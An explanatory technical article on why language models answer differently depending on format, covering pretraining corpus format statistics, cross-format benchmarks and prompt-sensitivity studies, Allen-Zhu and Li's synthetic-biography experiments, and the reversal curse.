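# How Pretraining Data and Format Diversity Produce Format-Specific Behaviour in Language Models

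## What training text contains and how format could shape answers

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, and it learns most of what it knows from an enormous body of existing text. The same model can answer a question correctly in one format but fail in another. Researchers have proposed several causes for this format-specific behaviour. One is that a fact may appear in only a few kinds of document in the training text, and the model may learn to produce it only in those.

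In *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) took the Wikipedia article on Masayoshi Soken, a Japanese video game composer, and blanked out the sentence on Soken's birthplace, university and degree subject. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the passage as a bedtime story with the same blanks, then asked GPT-4o to complete each version 100 times. In the published sample answers, the encyclopedia version correctly says that Soken studied chemistry at the Tokyo University of Science, while the story version says that Soken studied composition at the Tokyo College of Music. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and average accuracy was 48.0% for the encyclopedia passage and 25.9% for the story. The gap was wider for a question about the occupation of the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's father, at 78.3% against 28.5%.

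The passages are hand-picked, the model is from 2024, and the passages differ in more than format. The Wikipedia text still mentions that Soken turned down a career in science, which is a strong hint, while the story surrounds the blanks with Soken's love of music. But newer systems also change their answers with the format. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, 16 of 42 verdicts changed between multiple-choice and free-response versions of the same case.

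### Pretraining, content and format

During pretraining, developers run a model over a pretraining corpus of up to trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, define the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as a sum over every token of every document:

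$$\text{loss} = \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{corpus}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{|d|} -\log p_\theta\big(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}\big)$$

Here d runs over the documents, |d| is the number of tokens in a document, x_k is its k-th token, and p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token given all the earlier ones. A correct token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula treats tokens that carry a fact the same way as tokens that belong to the document's style. The model predicts "chemistry" from all the preceding text, including every sign that the text is an encyclopedia article.

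The distinction between content and format therefore has to come from outside the training text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses "topic" for a page's subject matter and "format" for its style, intent and venue, so a research paper about a legal issue has law as its topic and academic writing as its format. Lee and colleagues illustrate how the same content can appear in different formats by presenting one step of a mathematical derivation as a chatty blog post, a forum question with an answer, and a textbook passage.

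Format also includes, at a lower level, the notation in which a document reaches the corpus. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, describes a stored document as f(c), a content c after some operation f such as text extraction or PDF conversion. The model trains on f(c), never on c alone. Notation varies widely between corpora. Freeburg cut long documents into fixed windows and found no headings, list markers or similar markup in 88.9% of windows from C4, an older web corpus, and in 15.3% of windows from a newer collection that software had converted from PDFs. The hypothesis below is mainly about kinds of document, but a document's notation can reveal its kind.

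### Which formats web text comes in

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. The archive omits pages behind a login, including a lot of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

Wettig and colleagues sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of this archive into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had a large language model label example pages, then trained small classifiers to label the rest the same way. They also recorded how two popular quality filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score high on educational value, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives percentages for some of the formats.

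| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge article (e.g. Wikipedia) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
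| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| FAQ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The four largest formats make up just over half of the unfiltered corpus. The two explicit question-and-answer formats make up only 1.2%, even though people mostly use language models by asking them questions. The choice of filter greatly changes these shares. FineWeb-Edu more than quadruples the share of knowledge articles, and DCLM-fasttext nearly triples that of creative writing.

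The small shares are rough estimates, since the format classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of the pages where the large model was confident, on average, but on only 80.5% in its worst category. Other schemes also divide the web differently. The classifier in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) put 27.1% of English web text under "informative description" and 6.5% under "interactive discussion", and neither category closely matches those in the table.

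The English figures also don't carry over to other languages. News makes up more than 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin web corpora in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), but 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) found different mixes of content types across six European languages processed with the same pipeline.

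Corpora change over time too. By Freeburg's count, books fell from roughly 15% of the Pile (2020) to about 0.2% of Dolma (2024), both open corpora. The leading companies mostly don't disclose what they train on, so all of these numbers describe open data.

### The hypothesis in three claims

1. The pretraining corpus pairs facts and skills with formats unevenly. Some facts turn up in many kinds of document, others in one or two.
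2. The model learns some of these pairings, so that the format becomes part of what triggers the answer.
3. The model then fails when a prompt combines a fact with a format that never accompanied it in training.

The corpus studies give the first claim less support than one might expect. Wettig and colleagues measured how far topic and format overlap with normalised mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

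where I(T;F) is the information that topic and format share and H is the entropy, or spread, of each. A value of 0 means that a page's topic gives no clue to its format, and 1 means that each fixes the other. They got about 0.10. There were sensible exceptions, such as software development going with documentation, but most pairs were close to independent. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web documents by subject, document type and other properties, and its categories overlapped about as weakly, at 0.08 on average in a random test sample.

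But none of these studies counts individual facts, and 24 topics are too coarse to settle a claim about them. Suppose that half of all facts about composers occur only in encyclopedia articles and the other half only in forum posts, and that every other subject splits the same way. Topic and format would be independent, with an NMI of 0, even though every fact would be missing from one of the two formats.

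By contrast, Lee and colleagues observe that a corpus rarely contains a piece of knowledge only once. Their example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models and led to many tutorials, blog posts and forum answers. So the first claim is probably weak for famous facts and much stronger for obscure ones, like a game composer's degree.

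Earlier research on shortcut learning, which Freeburg summarises, provides a general reason for the second claim. It found that a model's reliance on a cue depends more on how reliably the cue predicts and how easy it is to extract than on how often it appears. If a fact occurs only in encyclopedia articles, encyclopedic style is an easy cue that always accompanies it. However, the second claim is limited to "some" because a visible feature of the format need not become a cue. In Freeburg's own tests on five models, deleting headings and similar announcements made the following prose harder to predict, but rewriting them in a different notation made no difference.

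### The exposure table and its empty cell

The third claim concerns combinations that the model has never met. An exposure table, which sets facts against formats and marks the pairings that occurred in training, makes the problem easy to see. Imagine a corpus that contains two of Zhou and Zhang's facts in the following pairings:

| | Encyclopedia article | Bedtime story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soken studied chemistry | seen | seen |
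| Chiang's father is a professor of mechanical engineering | seen | never seen |

The empty cell is a held-out pairing. The training text includes the fact about Chiang's father and it includes bedtime stories, but none of those stories contains the fact.

Write p for the probability that the model gives to the right answer in a cell, and n for the number of times that cell occurs in training. Let S and C stand for the facts about Soken and Chiang, and E and B for the encyclopedia and the bedtime story. The part of the loss that comes from these answers is

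$$L = -\,n_{SE}\log p_{SE} \;-\; n_{SB}\log p_{SB} \;-\; n_{CE}\log p_{CE}$$

The fourth term, −n_CB log p_CB, drops out because n_CB is zero. The probability of a correct answer in the empty cell can therefore be anything between 0 and 1 without changing the loss.

A model might learn either of two rules from this table. Under a general rule, it works out who the text is about and gives the right answer in any format. Under a format-bound rule, it does the same in the three cells seen in training, but in a bedtime story it makes Chiang's father a baker. Both rules can reach zero loss on the table, so repeating the same three pairings a million times would not distinguish between them.

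If anything, the rest of the corpus may make "baker" more likely. Fathers in children's stories tend to have storybook jobs, and every sentence that gives a father such a job trains the model to expect another. No training text directly corrects the model's answer for the empty cell, but the other text in that column still influences it.

The learning process fills the cell. All predictions come from the same parameters, so an update that makes the encyclopedia answer more likely usually shifts the story answer too. The size of that shift depends on whether the model uses the same internal computation for both prompts, which depends on its design, the training procedure and the other rows of the table. If thousands of other people appear in both columns, a single lookup that works from either format is a compact way to fit them all. Without those other people, a special case for Soken works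 just as well. These are only tendencies, and neither outcome is guaranteed.

Zhou and Zhang built such a table. They made 32 random token sequences for Wikipedia text and another 32 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each sequence appeared 8,192 times in its own source and never in the other, so half of the table was empty. They then trained a small model with 162 million parameters and tested it by placing the first few tokens of a sequence at the end of a passage from either source and measuring the probability the model assigned to the rest of the sequence.

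One of their comparisons shows how much the learning process can matter. They cut the same training text into either separate chunks, with every token counted towards the loss, or overlapping chunks, with only the second half of each counted. After 16 passes over the data, both models had learned the seen pairings almost perfectly, with an average probability above 99.9999% per token. On story sequences inside Wikipedia text, which neither model had seen, the one trained on separate chunks still averaged about 98.5% per token, and the one trained on overlapping chunks about 65%. At those averages, the first model would complete a hundred-token sequence about one time in five, and the second almost never. The exposure table was identical for both models, and they fit its filled cells almost equally well. However, random sequences are very different from facts about people, and a different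 model might behave differently.

Even 65% is far above the 12.5% that guessing among the random sequences' eight tokens would give, so recall can depend only partly on format.

### Not knowing the fact at all

A wrong answer in the story format is evidence of a format effect only if the model can answer correctly in another format. If the model has never learned what Chiang's father does, it will fail in every format.

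Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, build this condition into their measure. They put each question in four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Their measure of robustness is

$$\frac{\text{share of questions solved in all four formats}}{\text{share of questions solved in at least one format}}$$

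Questions that the model fails in every format drop out of both the top and the bottom.

"Solved in at least one format" is a lenient test of knowledge, though. Liu and colleagues ask each question in three wordings per format and count it as solved if at least two of the answers are right. A model that guessed at random on the true/false wordings would pass half the time, and its lucky guesses would be counted as knowledge that fails to carry over to other formats. A correct open-ended answer is much better evidence. A model is unlikely to guess the Tokyo University of Science, so when GPT-4o names it in the encyclopedia passage but misses it in the story, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be an uneven training corpus, hints in the Wikipedia text, or the difficulty of the story prompt, and only an experiment that controls the training data can tell these apart.

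## Measuring how much a model's answers depend on format

Benchmarks usually report an average score for each format, but a model can get the same average in two formats by answering very different sets of questions correctly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, once with the answer options in their original order and once with them shuffled. The model scored 56.7% and 57.5% respectively, but it got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only in the shuffled order. It answered only 42% of the questions correctly in both orders.

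If a model scores $a$ on a set of questions in one format and $b$ in another, the share it answers correctly in both is at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and at least $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative). With two scores of 60%, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Some changed answers are unrelated to format, because a model can answer the identical prompt differently each time. When Ku asked the same small model each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them. Ku therefore attributes the changes to chance rather than to the order of the options. To show a format effect, answers have to vary more between formats than they do between repeats of the same prompt.

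### One question in four formats

A fair comparison also needs the same questions in every format. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models averaged about 94% on single-answer multiple-choice questions and 87.5% on true/false questions. But each format used a different set of 32 questions, so the true/false questions may just have been harder.

Liu and colleagues built a matched test from 80,694 multiple-choice questions in six English and Chinese benchmarks. Four language models removed the questions that make no sense without their options, rewrote the rest, and checked each other's work. This left 11,842 items, each with three paraphrases in each of four formats, or 142,104 questions in total.

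One item gives figures for a small open economy and asks for its net exports, which are −50. The multiple-choice version lists four amounts. The true/false version states an amount and asks whether it is right. The fill-in-the-blank (cloze) version leaves the amount blank, and the open version asks for the amount directly.

Write $s_f(q)=1$ if the model solves item $q$ in format $f$ (at least two of three paraphrases right) and 0 otherwise. With $N$ items, the two main measures are

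$$\text{pass@4}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_f s_f(q)\ge 1\Big],\qquad \text{pass}^4=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_f s_f(q)=4\Big]$$

Pass@4 counts the items a model solves in at least one of the four formats, and pass^4 counts the items it solves in all four. The robustness ratio from the previous section is pass^4 divided by pass@4.

Suppose that two invented models take a test with ten items:

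| Format | Items that model A solves | Items that model B solves | Score of each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| True/false | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 30% |
| Open question | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 7 | 30% |

Models A and B have the same average score. Model A solves six of the ten items in at least one format and three in all four, so its pass@4 is 60%, its pass^4 is 30%, and the ratio of pass^4 to pass@4 is 50%. Model B solves nine items in at least one format but only two in all four, so its ratio is 2/9, or 22%.

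Model A's ratio is far from 100%, even though it is the highest possible given its scores. Pass^4 can't exceed the lowest of the four scores, and pass@4 can't be below the highest. A low ratio may therefore partly mean that some formats are harder than others.

Liu and colleagues' main model was GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Without further training, it solved 62.6% of the items as true/false questions but only 24.8% as cloze questions. With those scores, the ratio could have been as high as 40%, but it was 15.8%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the inconsistency. Larger models were more consistent. The ratio was 28.9% for GLM4-32B, and it rose from 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B to 20.7% for Llama-3.1-70B.

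### What fine-tuning changed

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on 9,476 of the items and tested it on the other 2,366. One training set contained every item in all four formats. In two smaller sets, only 30% of the items appeared in all four formats, and the rest were multiple choice only. They chose the 30% at random for one set and by how much the untuned model's accuracy varied between formats for the other. A control set had only multiple-choice questions, repeated until it was as large as the 30% sets. The table gives the test results in percent.

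| Training | pass@4 | pass^4 | Ratio | Multiple-choice score | Open-question score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.69 | 12.08 | 15.75 | 47.69 | 26.60 |
| All items in four formats | 92.22 | 19.61 | 21.26 | 52.65 | 34.21 |
| 30% in four formats, random | 90.41 | 16.95 | 18.75 | 51.56 | 30.66 |
| 30% in four formats, targeted | 90.15 | 17.75 | 19.69 | 51.11 | 30.71 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.57 | 12.09 | 14.82 | 53.20 | 26.57 |

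Multiple-choice training produced the best multiple-choice score but hardly changed pass^4. This control rules out the amount of training as the explanation for the other gains.

Looking only at items that the model solved as open questions limits the influence of lucky guesses. Dividing pass^4 by the open-question score gives the share of those items that the model also solved in the other three formats. That share rose from 45% to 57% after four-format training and stayed at about 45% after multiple-choice training. So guessing doesn't fully explain the improvement, although better answers to true/false questions contributed to it.

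On GLM4-9B, expanding 30% of the items recovered 65% of the full gain in pass^4 with random selection and 75% with targeted selection, a difference of only 19 test items. On Llama-3.1-8B, random selection recovered 94% and targeted selection 77%, so targeting has no clear advantage.

The gains were much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, an existing set of reasoning tasks that Liu and colleagues had not rewritten. Four-format training raised the open-question score from 23.4% to 24.6%, while multiple-choice training lowered it to 22.3%. Four-format training therefore helped on both tests, but some of the improvement on the main test probably comes from practice with its style of question.

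The test items were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model can't have improved by memorising their answers. Fine-tuning most likely helped the model use knowledge it already had when answering in the practised formats. But the experiment can't show whether uneven pretraining data caused the original inconsistency, because every run began with the same pretrained model and practice with open questions could help whatever the cause was.

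Liu and colleagues tested only on new items, but the 30% training sets could have provided a more direct test. Most items in these sets appear only as multiple choice, while the other three formats appear with other items, which leaves thousands of held-out pairings of item and format. Asking the model the multiple-choice items as open questions would show whether an answer learned in one format carries over to another.

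### Guesses, clues, rewrites and judges

Guessing inflates pass@4 in particular. A model that knew nothing would solve half of the true/false items and about 16% of the four-option ones by luck, so its pass@4 would be about 58% even if it failed every cloze and open question. Lucky matches almost disappear without options. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compared a model's answers to the same question in different languages, and the agreement expected by chance fell from about 0.25 with options to below 0.01 without them.

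Answer options also give clues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often pick the right option in popular benchmarks without seeing the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with options than without. Success on multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate what a model knows. How the model learned to answer such questions is a separate issue, which a later section covers.

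Answer options can also mislead models. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, compared answers to the same questions with and without options. In 19% of cases the model was right only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the list.

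Rewriting a question can change its difficulty or its answer. For example, someone can reject the statement that net exports are 150 without knowing that they are −50. Liu and colleagues had three people check a sample of the rewrites, which received average ratings of 97.8% for preserving the meaning and 91.7% for preserving the answer. If such faults occurred independently across paraphrases, even a perfect model would fail at least one format on about 8% of items. The screening also removed most of the original questions, so the results apply only to questions that convert well.

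Open-ended answers need a judge because a correct answer can take many forms. Liu and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their automatic scoring agreed with people on 95.3% of 200 sampled answers. This agreement is high enough to detect large format effects, but differences of a few percentage points could come from scoring errors.

Stricter scoring rules can make a model seem sensitive to format when it hardly is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. For open models on multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation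 of 28 points. When another language model scored the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Despite this reassuring result, correctness on individual questions can vary between templates. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions.

When a language model judges the answers, the wording of its own prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions five ways and ranked four models under each version. The models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between versions on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but never on a dialogue benchmark.

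### Separators, casing and paraphrases in 2023 and 2024

The best-known early measurements changed only the layout of a prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. A prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Answer", for example, can have the labels in capitals, a colon or a dash after them, and a line break or a double bar between the two parts. Sclar and colleagues defined the spread of a model on a task as

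$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i)-\min_i m(p_i)$$

where $m(p_i)$ is the accuracy with layout $p_i$. Their method for estimating it, FormatSpread, concentrates the testing on the layouts that look best and worst, since trying every layout on every question would cost too much.

Researchers tested 53 tasks with ten random layouts each. Across several open models, the median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout.

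These figures come mainly from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found to exaggerate the effect. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact matching on the start of the written answer, which gave even larger spreads but is just as rigid.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024 on the effects of paraphrasing prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, using 6.5 million test cases, and found that rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B.

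Sadrieh's own experiments on four models help explain why averages miss so much. The specific pairing of template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example, so its gains on some largely cancelled its losses on others.

### Measurements from 2026

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models free-form questions, along with validated paraphrases, using settings that removed random variation between runs. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, correctly answered 38.3% of a set of obscure factual questions in their original wording. Taking each question's most common result across all wordings gave almost the same score, 38.4%, but the result changed for 13.9% of the questions.

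Faghih and colleagues count a wrong answer and no answer as different results, so some of these changes are only from one to the other. One small model got only about 1% of the questions right, yet its result changed on 22% of them. The rate of changes in this test therefore overstates how often wording determines whether an answer is right or wrong.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters questions in ways that keep the correct answer the same and reports the largest drop in score from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For typos, odd spacing and similar changes to words, the largest drop was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. For paraphrases, it was 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Across all the models tested, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

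They also divided the variation in correctness into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from the prompts. With $Y=1$ for a right answer, $Y=0$ for a wrong one and $D$ for the item,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{items}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompts}}$$

A model that averages 50% might always solve the same half of the items, so all of the variation comes from the items. Or it might solve every item under half of the prompts and none under the rest, so all of the variation comes from the prompts. Real models fall in between, and prompts accounted for up to half of the total variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the prompts' share can include random variation.

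They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning before the answer, which may explain much of its loss. On Ku's law-school questions, GPT-5 with its normal reasoning scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under three very different instructions, and shuffling the options changed the result on only five of the 1,037 questions. But scores this close to 100% leave little room for a format effect to show. Faghih and colleagues also found that longer reasoning made Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent, although many inconsistencies remained.

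Newer models can still respond badly to a particular prompt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time on a legal classification task when the prompt used the benchmark's standard layout with worked examples. With a simpler prompt and no examples, the rate was 45.5%, close to the true share of "yes" answers, which was about half. The model evidently could do the task, but the first prompt biased it towards "yes".

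Format affects the most recent models less when the choice is simple. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in a game), and estimated the sure payment at which each model is indifferent. Changing the response format between multiple choice, free text and JSON (a structured data format) moved this amount by 0.43 tokens for Claude Opus 5, 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.02 for Grok 4.6 and 0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its amount moved the most. These models may be stable because they mostly calculate the average payoff, so the result is little evidence of how format affects factual recall.

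Format can also affect a model's accuracy when the facts are in the prompt. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, invented thousands of star systems, guilds and creatures and gave models the same facts about them as marked-up lists, plain text, prose or tables. Recall was nearly perfect in all four formats with short inputs, but at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between the best and worst format. No format was best for every model. Because the invented facts were absent from the models' training data, the difference can't be explained by models having seen these facts in some formats but not others during pretraining.

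## Why a memorised fact may be unavailable to a question

A language model can learn a document well enough to recite it and still fail a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using text about invented people. The hypothesis about uneven training text largely grew out of their result.

Questions about real people are a poor test, because a model that can say where Abraham Lincoln was born may have been trained on that question. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people and controlled all the training text about them. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a work city, which is where the employer has its headquarters. The first five attributes are random and independent, so a person's degree doesn't help predict their employer.

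In the basic version, each person has one six-sentence biography, which always presents the attributes in the same order. The full name appears only at the start, and later sentences use pronouns. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on all the biographies and nothing else.
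2. Fine-tune it on six questions about each person in one half of the population, such as which company Anya worked for.
3. Ask the same six questions about everyone in the other half, and accept only exact answers.

The test questions are held-out pairings of fact and format, because the model has read these facts only in biographies and has practised answering questions only about other people.

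After pretraining, the model predicted the attributes in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people could make its answers about them nearly perfect, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

### Different wording and different order

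Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded but in the fixed order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

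Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with five versions of each biography saw each version about a fifth as often. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra training.

The 9.7% average combines 33% accuracy on birth-date questions with an average of about 5% on the other five attributes. In the fixed order, the birth date always came directly after the name. Shuffling each person's single biography probably lowered the score because the birth date then came first for only about one person in six.

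The varied texts were all biographies, and none contained a question. So a fact doesn't have to appear in question form before a model can use it in an answer. Here, variety within one kind of document was enough, although researchers disagree about how much paraphrasing helps with real text.

### Where the employer can be read out

To find out why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers trained to predict information from a model's internal activations. They froze the pretrained model, fed it a biography and stopped just before each attribute. At each stop, they trained a probe to predict all the attributes still to come. If a probe can predict Anya's employer right after her name, the model has linked the employer to the name.

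The table gives the probe's accuracy for the first token of the employer's name. Always guessing the most common first token would be right 1.5% of the time.

| Attributes the model has already read | One fixed biography (%) | Five reworded and reordered biographies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1.2 | 99.9 |
| Two | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Three | 2.4 | 100 |
| Four | 99.5 | 100 |

The probe can't identify Anya's employer, Meta, when the model has read only the part of her fixed biography that gives her birth date (October 2, 1996), birthplace (Princeton) and university (MIT). It can identify the employer only after the model has also read her major and the opening words of the next sentence. With varied biographies, the probe identifies the employer 99.9% of the time, even before the model has read any attributes.

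The difference makes sense in terms of what each text trains the model to predict. The fixed biography trains the probability

$$p_\theta(\text{Meta}\mid \text{Anya, birth date, Princeton, MIT, communications})$$

whereas the question depends on

$$p_\theta(\text{Meta}\mid \text{Anya, a question about her employer}).$$

The name appears in both the biography and the question, so the model could have relied on the name alone, but other details in the biography also identify the person. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, or about 13.4 million combinations for only 100,000 people, so a birth date and a city identify almost everyone as reliably as a name does. A model that uses "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" to predict "Meta" can predict the biography perfectly, but it can't answer a question that supplies only the name.

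Reordering the sentences makes this detour unreliable because the employer sometimes comes before the birth date and the city, and only the name always precedes it. Five random orders put the employer first at least once for only about 60% of people, yet when Allen-Zhu and Li reordered the sentences without rewording them, the probe found the employer from the start of the biography 97% of the time. The model apparently learned to link employers to names in general, including for people whose biographies never put the employer first.

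Two further experiments support this account. When the single fixed biography repeated the full name in every sentence, the probe could identify the employer more than half the time, three sentences before it appeared. In another dataset, the university always came before the major, while the order of the other attributes varied. The probe predicted the major much better after the university had appeared, which suggests that the model had linked the two attributes.

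A failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since a simple classifier may miss it. But Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes on inputs containing only a person's name, and across datasets the probes' accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. Fine-tuning seems to have worked only when pretraining had already linked the fact to the name.

### Adding questions or better-documented people

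The timing of the questions also matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training, the model saw everyone's biographies and the questions about half of the people during pretraining. It then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one fixed biography per person. Training on the questions during pretraining fills the same cells of the exposure table as training on them afterwards, so the difference in results comes from the learning process, as it did in Zhou and Zhang's experiment.

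This mixture was far from realistic, however. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens, compared with about 1% for explicit question-and-answer formats in the web corpus described earlier. The training questions also had the same wording as the test questions. The model learned in an unusual order, too. It first learned the answers about the training half, then those people's biographies, then the other people's biographies, and finally how to answer questions about those other people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Lower shares of questions worked less well, especially with the least varied biographies.

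Mixing formats can also make a model worse at recalling facts in one of those formats when it has little spare capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. A model that also saw the same facts as questions and answers could complete only 18.8%, though it answered the questions almost perfectly. They chose enough people to fill the model's capacity, so the result may not apply to larger models.

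Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 more people, called celebrities, and gave each one five reworded and reordered biographies to imitate the varied text about famous people in real corpora. The original people kept a single biography with its sentences in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. When the biographies were written by a language model in a more natural style, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

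So an obscure fact doesn't always need several versions of its own. But the benefit depended on the documents being similar. Replacing the celebrity documents with ordinary books and Wikipedia articles didn't solve the problem, and even small differences, such as a fixed sentence order for the original people only, weakened the benefit.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

Word order in the training text can also limit the direction in which a model can use a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. Some statements began with the name, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others began with the description. Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order.

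When the question followed the order of the training text, GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. In the opposite order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so this isn't a failure of logic.

If name A always comes before description B in the text, training adjusts

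$$p_\theta(B\mid A)$$

and never directly adjusts

$$p_\theta(A\mid B).$$

The fixed biographies have a similar problem, because they train the model to predict the employer from everything before it, while the question gives it different text to predict from. Paraphrases that keep the original order don't help with reversal, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, reordering also helped more than rewording.

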